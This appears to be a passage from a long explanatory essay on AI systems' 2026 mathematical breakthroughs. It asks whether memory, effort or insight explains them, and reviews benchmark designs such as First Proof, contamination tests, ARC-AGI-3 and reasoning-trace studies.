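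*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks the argument, simplifies it and makes it somewhat more general. It traces the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to three earlier groups of mathematicians. The main tools were therefore old, and the new step was to use them on a question about points in the plane.

Experts were still impressed. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* quotes Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation" if a person had written it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result from an autonomous AI that was exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Mathematicians improved on the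 result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

The effort is harder to judge. The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption* reports that OpenAI ran the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so this result was the best of a larger number of tries. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a different system, made of many agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on the conjecture without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system kept its partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose what to try next. This persistence led to a 22-page draft with the same central idea as the OpenAI model's disproof.

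The researchers knew by then that a counterexample existed, while most earlier mathematicians had tried to prove the conjecture. Even so, the rediscovery suggests that broad knowledge and patient work were enough to find this idea once someone looked for a counterexample.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with the help of AI. The conjecture is about maps that take in a few numbers and return the same number of them, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map stretches space by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo it.

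A counterexample is a single list of formulas, which anyone can check with routine algebra. The hard part is finding it among infinitely many candidates. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* suggests that the AI combined an extensive computer search with some sort of intuition from its training. Of the 2026 results, this one looks most like persistence with a good verifier, though the search needed some guidance because nobody can try infinitely many formulas.

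### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. In September OpenAI proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. A Live Science article from that month, *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

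If every agent ran the whole time, they used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years. A mathematician who works 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours, although an hour of an agent's work is not the same as an hour of a person's.

This is out-persisting on an enormous scale, but Pagel objects to calling it brute force and says such systems work more like a research team. They propose a strategy, split the problem into smaller claims and try to prove each one, while some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. Such a system needs judgement to choose the strategy and recognise the dead ends.

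People also disagree about where the strategy came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his and Alpöge's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the agents mainly carried out other people's idea, and the 88 hours are evidence of persistence. If OpenAI is right, the agents also had to find the idea.

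On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down without any outside force. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this result as stronger than OpenAI's. The new proof makes the earlier idea look more valuable, but it doesn't settle who had it first.

### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls calling that day arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. Retraction Watch reported that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Mowshowitz's October post *New Math from OpenAI* says that the model had received about 4,000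 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

The model made some progress on about 9 per cent of the problems. The total effort was large, but OpenAI spread it across thousands of problems instead of persisting with each one.

Earlier success rates were lower. In March Tao put the success rate of AI tools on any given Erdős problem at 1 or 2 per cent. In May a Google DeepMind team announced that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 per cent, for a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine. The lists differed in difficulty, and OpenAI's 9 per cent includes partial progress, so these rates don't measure improvement exactly. But OpenAI's model made its progress mostly from single prompts, so hundreds of restarts by users can't explain its rate. Either its individual attempts had become better, or each had become much longer, since one prompt can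 start many hours of work.

Most of the problems got only one prompt, so the release can't show whether a tenth attempt would have solved many of the other 91 per cent or hardly any.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The results of 6 October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in the theory of computation. It concerns puzzles in which a solver colours the points of a network, and a rule on each link makes the colour at one end determine the colour at the other. When some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly, but the conjecture is about puzzles where even the best colouring breaks a few. In some puzzles, a colouring exists that obeys 99 per cent of the rules, while in others no colouring obeys more than 1 per cent. The conjecture is that, with enough colours available, telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means it is as hard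 as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The result sets limits on many other problems. A well-known method for Max-Cut, for instance, always gets at least about 87.8 per cent of the best possible answer. The proof implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

In his October blog post *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Computer scientists usually prove that a problem is hard by showing how to turn a problem already known to be hard into the new one, and most of the ideas go into the construction that does this. Moshkovitz's description distinguishes this proof from the unit-distance proof, which mathematicians called a new use of old tools.

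This is one expert's early judgement, and someone may still find a precursor to the construction in an obscure paper, as happened with the Erdős problems in October 2025. However, few people were better placed than Moshkovitz to recognise one. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, so any doubt is only about how new the idea is.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a smooth formula predicts how many there are below any given number. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. If it is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number.

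*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, describes the three steps of the proof that Alpöge and Claude released on 20 November. The first step shows that a certain sum over the primes stays below a bound throughout long ranges of numbers. The second shows that any zero to the right of the critical line would make the sum exceed that bound, so there is no such zero. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeros to rule out the left side too. The second and third steps are well understood, so all the difficulty lies in the first, which uses established tools from several branches of number theory.

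*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes where the new idea came from. The mathematician Sergei Stepanov had already proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, using functions that equal zero many times over at the same point. This repetition has no obvious counterpart in the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge was working with two ideas from a toy version of the problem and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. This led Alpöge and Claude to consider chains of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating one repetition.

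Claude then proposed that the chain have about √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, or about a million lifts for numbers up to a trillion. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians, and says that Claude made tens of such suggestions and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

By this account, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied many of the decisive ideas. The account comes from an Anthropic employee describing an Anthropic product, though Alpöge also had an obvious reason to claim more of the credit.

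The letter's timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI's release included a related argument, to 16 November. But by August, Anthropic had already published an attempt by Claude. Nobody can calculate how good each attempt was, because the number of failed attempts in those weeks is unknown.

### The length of the Riemann proof

The first Lean proof filled 175,187 files, only one of which contained comments. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed within a day that the proof was correct. Several independent proof checkers accepted it, and two programs confirmed that it proved the right statement.

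The proof's length mostly reflects how Alpöge and Claude wrote it. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. A mathematician writing for human readers can cite such a theory in one line.

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. They could remove only about 8 per cent, and the shortened version never ran. Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, then rewrote the proof with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the compact version proves exactly the same theorems. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists several accounts in ordinary mathematical English, which are shorter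 still:

| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| First Lean proof | 17.4 million lines |
| Readable Lean version | about 300,000 lines |
| Compact Lean version | about 76,000 lines |
| Michael Rubinstein's draft explanation | 265 pages |
| Jimmie Adriazola's readable account | 73 pages |
| Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages |

The accounts in English leave some steps unproved. Rubinstein's draft, for example, reduces the main estimate to thirteen assumptions and relies on the Lean proof for them. But the Lean versions are complete, and the first is about 230 times as long as the last. The number of good ideas in the argument can't have fallen nearly as much, so 17.4 million lines are no evidence that Claude succeeded through sheer volume. A short version doesn't show that the search was short either, since a 45-page outline leaves out the dead ends.

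### The case for memory and effort

One can explain much of this without assuming that the machines have better ideas. *The fall of the theorem economy*, which the mathematician David Bessis wrote in the spring, gives a reason to expect successes like these. Often one mathematician poses a problem, a second invents a concept for another purpose, and years later a third notices that the concept solves the problem. Bessis calls the store of unnoticed connections "the Overhang", and expects it to be gigantic. A typical mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions, or less than 0.1 per cent, whereas developers can train a model on nearly all of them. On this view, AI is succeeding by connecting ideas that people have already had.

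The unit-distance proof fits this very well. The Riemann proof fits it in part, since it draws on known tools from many fields. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted the steps of five Lean proofs, two of them found with AI, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, the most of the five, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps connected different fields. Zador compares Claude's wide and deep search to Deep Blue's. But Zador isn't a mathematician and used a program to sort the files, partly by name. The count may also overstate the breadth of the idea, because the proof had to build so much of its own background theory.

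Effort explains more of the success. OpenAI used up to 100 agent-years on one problem and tried thousands of others. Someone who tries enough famous problems will solve a few that happened to be easier than they looked, and the public remembers the successes. Tao described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's April article *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

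However, this view leaves open why the specialists failed. Plausibly, no expert in algebraic number theory had looked for a counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture. That explanation is much less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which number theorists had studied for more than 160 years with most of these tools available. Anyone who holds this view must also explain Moshkovitz's verdict, perhaps by arguing that it was mistaken or that there is a forerunner nobody has found yet. And if every idea that combines older ideas counts as memory, then human mathematicians rarely have insights either. Bessis once had an idea that felt like a stroke of genius, and he still regards it as the high point of his career, though he later discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in another branch of mathematics.

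### The case for insight

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens the argument that AI only solved problems that happened to be easy. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who points out that people had named this problem in advance as the sign of very advanced AI. A week before the proof was announced, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected one around 2035.

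Some steps in the proofs look like insight. Choosing √X lifts made the estimate work where no other known approach had, and Alpöge's letter presents the choice as obvious only in hindsight. The new construction in the Unique Games proof may be another example. The mathematician Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", a reference to a move the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which commentators first took for a mistake and later admired.

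A good idea should also help with other problems, and some of these ideas have. Within days, mathematicians applied techniques related to the unit-distance proof to other problems. According to McBurnett, the company Axiom took less than ten days after the Riemann announcement to extend the method to a more general form of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems hold. A search that stumbled on a proof would be unlikely to produce a method that works so soon in another setting.

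The case for insight also has weaknesses. The idea behind the Riemann proof came partly from a human expert who had prepared for the problem since student days, and the same may be true of the Navier–Stokes proof. Many of the favourable verdicts came within days, before anyone could have searched the literature thoroughly. The Lean and Mathlib communities referred to "the new ideas in this proof" in a statement they wrote a day after the release, when nobody had read the whole proof. A brilliant step may also have come after many poor ones that nobody reported.

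The results probably don't all have the same explanation. Breadth of knowledge explains most of the unit-distance proof, and guided search explains most of the Jacobian counterexample. The Unique Games proof is the best evidence that an AI system had a new idea, because an expert identified the new part and, as far as anyone has reported, no human collaborator had supplied it. In the Riemann proof, the insight seems to have come from both Alpöge and Claude.

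### How Tao's assessment changed

Tao followed these events closely and revised only some of his views. In March he still saw AI tools as machines that jump over low walls. That month, Klowden and Tao (2026) wrote in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that deep conjectures were out of reach for a fully autonomous AI. They thought it plausible that AI would soon greatly help people with such conjectures, but would have hesitated to call this help genuinely intelligent thought.

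Two months later an autonomous model disproved the unit-distance conjecture. By August, Tao had predicted a move "from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance" in a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians. McBurnett recounts that Tao urged mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it. He thought the most valuable step was to find a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

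In the autumn Tao told the video channel Numberphile that mathematics was leaving its heroic age, in which one person could work alone for years on a great problem, and entering an industrial one. He still expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved. Zador reports that on a podcast in October, weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, Tao called the Riemann hypothesis out of reach for the AI of the time. He thought people and AI together might get further with it around 2050, but the proof came five weeks after the podcast.

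Tao was clearly wrong about the date, but he may have been right about what the proof would need. According to Zador, Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador emphasises that the proof seems to have needed no new type of mathematics. But it links so many fields that it could well contain a new connection, in which case Tao was wrong about who could find it.

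### Proofs that nobody understands

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof like this isn't much of an achievement, because a proof should be something people can understand and share. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then follow the proof and see for themselves that the theorem was true, without having to trust anyone. A computer can confirm that 17 million lines contain no errors, but nobody comes to understand the theorem that way.

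Bessis makes a related argument, starting from the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Mathematicians traditionally gave their highest rewards for theorems because theorems were hard to fake, and someone who solved a great conjecture had almost certainly invented valuable new concepts on the way. Bessis thinks AI has broken this link between proving theorems and inventing concepts. To illustrate the danger, Bessis imagined a company that spends billions on the Riemann hypothesis and produces a two-million-line Lean proof that nobody can read. Bessis didn't expect exactly this to happen, but within the year Alpöge and Claude released a proof nearly nine times as long.

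If Bessis is right, a theorem no longer proves that its solver had an insight, which is a serious problem for anyone who argues from the results alone. But it would not follow that the solver had none. Insight concerns how someone found a solution, not how clear it is to readers, so a mathematician with illegible handwriting may have had a brilliant idea, and a clear paper may contain nothing new.

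A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis appeared, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 false statements. The whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

Mathematicians have lived with unreadable proofs before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check far more cases than a person could. The profession accepted the result after an intense debate. There is more hope of understanding the Riemann proof, because it isn't just a long list of cases. Within ten days people had shortened it, mapped it and begun to explain it, which suggests that the original was unreadable mainly because nobody had tried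 to make it readable.

This work isn't finished, and AI has done much of it. Rubinstein directed Claude and two other AI systems to write the 265-page draft. Tao has called AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI tends to dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. A few days after the announcement, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Pagel expects the proof to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody has identified them yet.

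For the same reason, nobody can yet rule out that those lines contain important new ideas. Calling the proof a triumph of memory and effort is also a claim about an argument that no person has read in full. The parts that people have begun to understand, such as the chain of √X lifts, look the most like insight. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow and thinks mathematics still lacks the right concepts for this proof. In his view, "any real difficulty is an indication our setup is just dumb at the moment".

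## Tests that separate memory, effort and insight

The proofs of 2026 are hard to attribute to memory, effort or insight because the AI systems had read more than their human rivals, worked for more hours, and may have had better ideas. An experimenter can separate these factors by holding two fixed and varying the third. If a system solves more problems than a mathematician with the same knowledge and the same number of hours, it probably had better ideas. If its lead disappears when both have the same hours, the lead came from effort.

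In practice nobody can give a mathematician everything a language model has read, or take it out of the model again. Most tests therefore remove one advantage and measure how much of the success is left, as Hackenburg and colleagues did when they slowed their AI persuaders to human speed. Six changes to a test are especially useful:

| Change to the test | Advantage it removes | What could still explain a success |
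|---|---|---|
| Use unpublished problems | Remembered answers | Knowledge of similar proofs |
| Reword the questions | Familiar wording | Knowledge of the subject |
| Allow a single attempt | Restarting and picking the best result | Very long work within that attempt |
| Give people and AI equal time or cost | Extra hours or money | Greater knowledge, or faster work |
| Remove search tools | Fetched documents | Stored knowledge |
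| Score by number of actions | Trial and error | Long calculation between actions |

### Finding out whether a model has seen the questions

Exams for people rest on the assumption that candidates haven't memorised large parts of the internet, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. She describes some ways to check whether a model has seen a test before, such as comparing its results on old and new questions. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The earlier problems were therefore probably in its training data, though a careful tester would also check that the later ones weren't harder.

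Another test is to change a question without changing its answer. Researchers at Apple added useless remarks to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The answer is 190 with or without the remark about size, yet every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such remarks added. Useless remarks can mislead people too, so the test needs human scores on both versions.

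A tester can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tell the model which option is right, and ask it to fill in the hidden one. Knowing the subject helps only a little, because the question's author could have chosen almost any wrong answer. A model that reproduces a long wrong answer word for word has probably seen the question.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) combined several of these methods. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B on questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. All six models are far behind those of late 2026.

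They first searched the web for 513 of the questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the right answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word sequences. By this test, 13.8 per cent of the questions were contaminated. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7 per cent, or six questions out of nine. A question can be on the web without being in a model's training data, and the reverse is also possible. They also say that contamination raised scores by about three to five points, but they got this figure by multiplying the accuracy, the contamination rate and 0.4, not by measuring the effect.

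In the test with hidden options, the models restored the exact wording 14.2 per cent of the time on average, and at least half of the words 45.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead removed a word from the question, the models supplied it 47.4 per cent of the time. Reddy M and Karmakar counted a question as memorised if a model passed either test, which gives their headline figure of 72.5 per cent.

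That figure is probably much too high, because they assumed that a model which had never seen the question would have almost no chance of guessing the missing word, as if it picked at random from the whole vocabulary. Anyone who knows English can often fill such a gap from the rest of the sentence. Wrong options can also be predictable, since after 10, 20 and 30 the fourth may well be 40. The 14.2 per cent is more convincing, though a proper baseline would require people or models that had certainly never seen the questions.

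The researchers also had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 56.4 per cent with plain paraphrases, and to 54.5 per cent with versions that described the main subject instead of naming it. The paper's breakdown by field implies a larger fall for these indirect versions, 11.5 points instead of 7.0. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points in both law and ethics, but by only 2.1 in history. Indirect descriptions add a reasoning step, so they would make the questions harder even for a solver with no memory of the test. GPT-4o scored nearly nine points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals.

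DeepSeek-R1's results look wrong. It answered only 29 per cent of the original questions correctly, hardly better than guessing among four options, and never restored an option or word exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the ideas in the test but not the wording. A scoring fault is more likely, since a program that couldn't find the answer in R1's long output would also produce these results.

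Even proof of contamination would not show that a model needed its memory to answer. A student who has seen the exam in advance may also know the subject. Testing whether the model can answer without memory of the questions requires questions that nobody could have seen.

### First Proof

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had solved all of them but kept the solutions off the internet and out of talks. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that they did this because AI systems are now so good at searching the literature, and at translating a question from one form into another, that it is hard to separate these skills from problem-solving. The group posted the solutions in encrypted form and released the key about a week later.

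The mathematicians tried the problems on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, allowing one attempt per question and internet search. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that the team found only two correct AI proofs, for the ninth and tenth problems, and that a nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A sketch of the proof for the first problem had also leaked, through an archived copy of its author's website. The models still failed to solve that problem, so either they didn't find the sketch or they couldn't complete it.

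OpenAI gave the same ten problems to a model that was still in training, and judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct. But its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. The improvement from two proofs to five could have come from a better model, more attempts or human help.

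For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. Four systems received ten new problems and had 24 hours to solve them without human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. While selecting the problems, the organisers had given several leading models 30 minutes on each candidate, and none solved any of the final ten. At least one of the four competing systems solved seven of them.

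The people who set each problem wrote down beforehand what was new in their own solution and how hard it had been to find. This was the most useful part of the design, because it lets readers judge how much a success depended on knowledge. Richard Schwartz, for example, set a problem related to how short and wide a paper strip can be and still form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He had published a proof of a closely related result after working on it, on and off, for about four years. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew that proof would solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

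Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof. One followed the paper line by line in places and reused its labels, but never cited it. All three had to recognise that the paper was relevant and translate the argument into a different setting, which takes skill. But Schwartz estimated that knowing the paper saved them most of the work. The systems could download papers during the test, so it would take a second run without internet access to tell whether they had the proof in stored knowledge or downloaded it.

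On a problem about weighted sums of random events, the human authors' main idea was to link the problem to a conjecture almost 40 years old, which they thought took broad knowledge to spot. ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, relied on a criterion that was practically a special case of that conjecture but did not identify the link. It still proved the inequality for a family of cases that appears to be new. The system produced a useful idea of its own but failed to draw on broad knowledge, which language models are supposed to do best.

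The strongest sign of insight came from a problem about an equation with random disturbances. Its three authors had spent four to five weeks on it and needed one another's expertise. One system solved it by a different route, which impressed the referees. But they also found that all four systems' answers to this problem were missing citations, so some of the ideas may have come from papers the systems didn't name.

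### More effort or a better model

The third round, in October, permits a rough comparison between effort and the quality of the model. First Proof (2026) reports these results for three of the five systems:

| System | Problems solved, out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, one query per problem | 7 | $36 |
| ProofCouncil, based on GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| Humanize, based on Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

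ProofCouncil is a harness, a program that calls models many times, splits problems into steps and checks the results. Using largely GPT-6 Astra, it solved two more problems than a single query to that model and cost about 52 times as much. Humanize spent about as much as ProofCouncil but used a weaker model whose weights anyone can download, and every proof it submitted contained major errors. On these problems, a better model improved results far more than extra effort did.

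The comparison isn't exact. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Claude and Gemini models among those ProofCouncil used, so the model was not quite constant. Humanize ran Kimi K3 on its own computers, so a dollar may have bought a different amount of work. A lead of two problems out of ten could also be luck. Above all, GPT-6 Astra may know much more mathematics than Kimi K3. First Proof can separate effort from the quality of the model, but it can't show how much of that quality comes from knowledge and how much from ideas.

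Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to improve long runs by giving them a better working record. Their harness, Ansatz, described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, stores accepted claims together with the claims they depend on. It also keeps a separate map of plans, obstacles and dead ends that later sessions can consult. On the ten problems from June, a plain run passed four by the researchers' criterion, and Ansatz passed all ten, although one of its answers was only partial. AI models graded the answers, and Jiang and colleagues warn that experts might judge them differently. Ansatz could also keep searching for longer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of better memory and more persistence.

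A fixed budget makes the amount of effort easier to compare. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test in which five models had one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. The models could not have memorised the answers unless someone had solved a conjecture in a paper that the testers didn't know about. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and found a counterexample to another. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two versions of Claude Fable, settled none. A difference of two conjectures is too small to rank any of these models above another.

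A pricing mistake in the same test showed how much the score can depend on the spending limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra, so the testers used a cheaper model's price, and the unsuccessful attempts actually cost between $545 and $572. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture for $405, which was over the limit. The testers didn't count it, but a limit about a third higher would have raised the score from two to three. Even with equal spending, models can do different amounts of thinking because their prices per token differ.

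### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Mathematics rewards knowledge so much that some researchers prefer games nobody has seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of such games, in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player uses in comparison with people who were also new to the game. If a person needs *h* actions for a level and the AI system needs *a*, the system's score for that level is

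$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum. A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent. This makes it hard to succeed by trying everything, which a program could otherwise do in many small games.

When the foundation released the test, people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. Much stronger models have come out since, so those scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

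The main objection is to squaring the ratio of the person's actions to the system's. A system that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the person scores only 25 per cent, which sounds like failure. A total of 1 per cent could mean that a system solved every level slowly or solved one level in a hundred efficiently. Reporting the share of levels finished next to the score would help. The human standard is also demanding because it comes from one of the best first-time players rather than a typical one.

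Counting actions leaves out the computation a system does between them. A model might write 100,000 tokens of analysis before each move and still get a high score, much as AlphaZero examined few chess positions but did a lot of arithmetic on each. A high score would show that a system learns from few observations, but not that it learns with little effort. It also wouldn't entirely rule out memory as an explanation, since both people and models may know from other games that keys usually open doors.

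### Apparent insight in reasoning traces

Reasoning models sometimes write something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", change their approach and reach the right answer. DeepSeek's researchers highlighted such passages in 2025, and many readers took them for moments of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether models' answers are more often correct when they change approach in this way.

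They trained small models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of a car's way. They saved a copy of each model every 50 training steps and tested every copy on the same questions, eight times at each of four randomness settings. They then used GPT-4o to search more than a million reasoning traces for places where the model had dropped one strategy for another. GPT-4o's labels agreed well with those of human readers.

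| Model and task | Traces with a change of strategy | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

On mathematics, traces with a change of strategy were right much less often. On crosswords they were right more often, though that difference could be due to chance once the researchers accounted for which clues were involved. In the paper's overall figures for the smallest model, 2.6 per cent of traces with a change were correct, compared with 16.4 per cent of those without. This comparison makes the changes look worse than they were, because more than four fifths of them came from Rush Hour puzzles, which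 the model almost never solved with or without a change.

The researchers also defined a stricter kind of "Aha!" moment. To qualify, all earlier copies of the model must have failed on the problem and rarely changed strategy, and the current copy must do better when it changes strategy than it does on average. Fewer than 2 per cent of samples met this definition. Changes of strategy did not become more helpful as training went on.

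d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that these changes are a symptom of unstable reasoning. That may be true, but their data can't show that changing strategy does harm. A model may change course mainly when its first approach is going badly, just as people who call a plumber have more leaks than people who don't. When the researchers compared answers to the same mathematics problem, the smallest model's gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. Some attempts at the same problem also start worse than others, and a fairer test would take one bad start and compare carrying on with switching.

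They did run one true experiment, in which they asked the smallest model the same questions again with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. On crosswords it rose by less than half a percentage point. Answering again also gave the model more time to work, so the gain may be due to persistence rather than a new way of seeing the problem.

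All of these results depend on what the model wrote, and a trace doesn't show the computation that produced each token. A model may write "wait" because training rewarded texts that contain it. It may change its approach without saying so, which this study would miss. It may also recall an answer from its training data and write a derivation that leads to it, so that the trace looks like reasoning even though the answer came from memory. Mathematicians studied o3-mini-high's traces for Epoch AI in 2025, and their impressions have the same weakness.

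To find out what caused an answer, a researcher has to intervene, for example by deleting a step to see whether the answer changes, or hiding a relevant theorem to see whether the model still finds the proof. Mitchell notes that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design such controls, because their subjects can't explain themselves either. Her example from AI is a program that classified skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant ones often included a ruler.

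### Judgement in open-ended work

Most of these tests have a checkable right answer. In November 2026 Epoch AI instead gave six recent models tasks from its own work as a research group and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model reached the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that staff standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

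On the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, had trouble telling which findings mattered, and tended to stay with their first attempt even though they could have tried again. This is evidence that AI doesn't always persist longer than people. In the FrontierMath Erdős test, by contrast, all 66 of GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful attempts continued until the budget ran out. The difference is probably that a verifier keeps rejecting bad proofs of a conjecture, whereas nothing rejects a mediocre research report. The models couldn't screen the reports themselves, because they preferred their own work to better work by people.

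Epoch's test can't rule out that the models lacked knowledge rather than judgement. An employee knows what colleagues have already tried and what the organisation considers a good report, and the instructions may have left out much of this. The models might also have done better with a harness that forced them to revise their work. And the graders came from the organisation whose habits set the standard.

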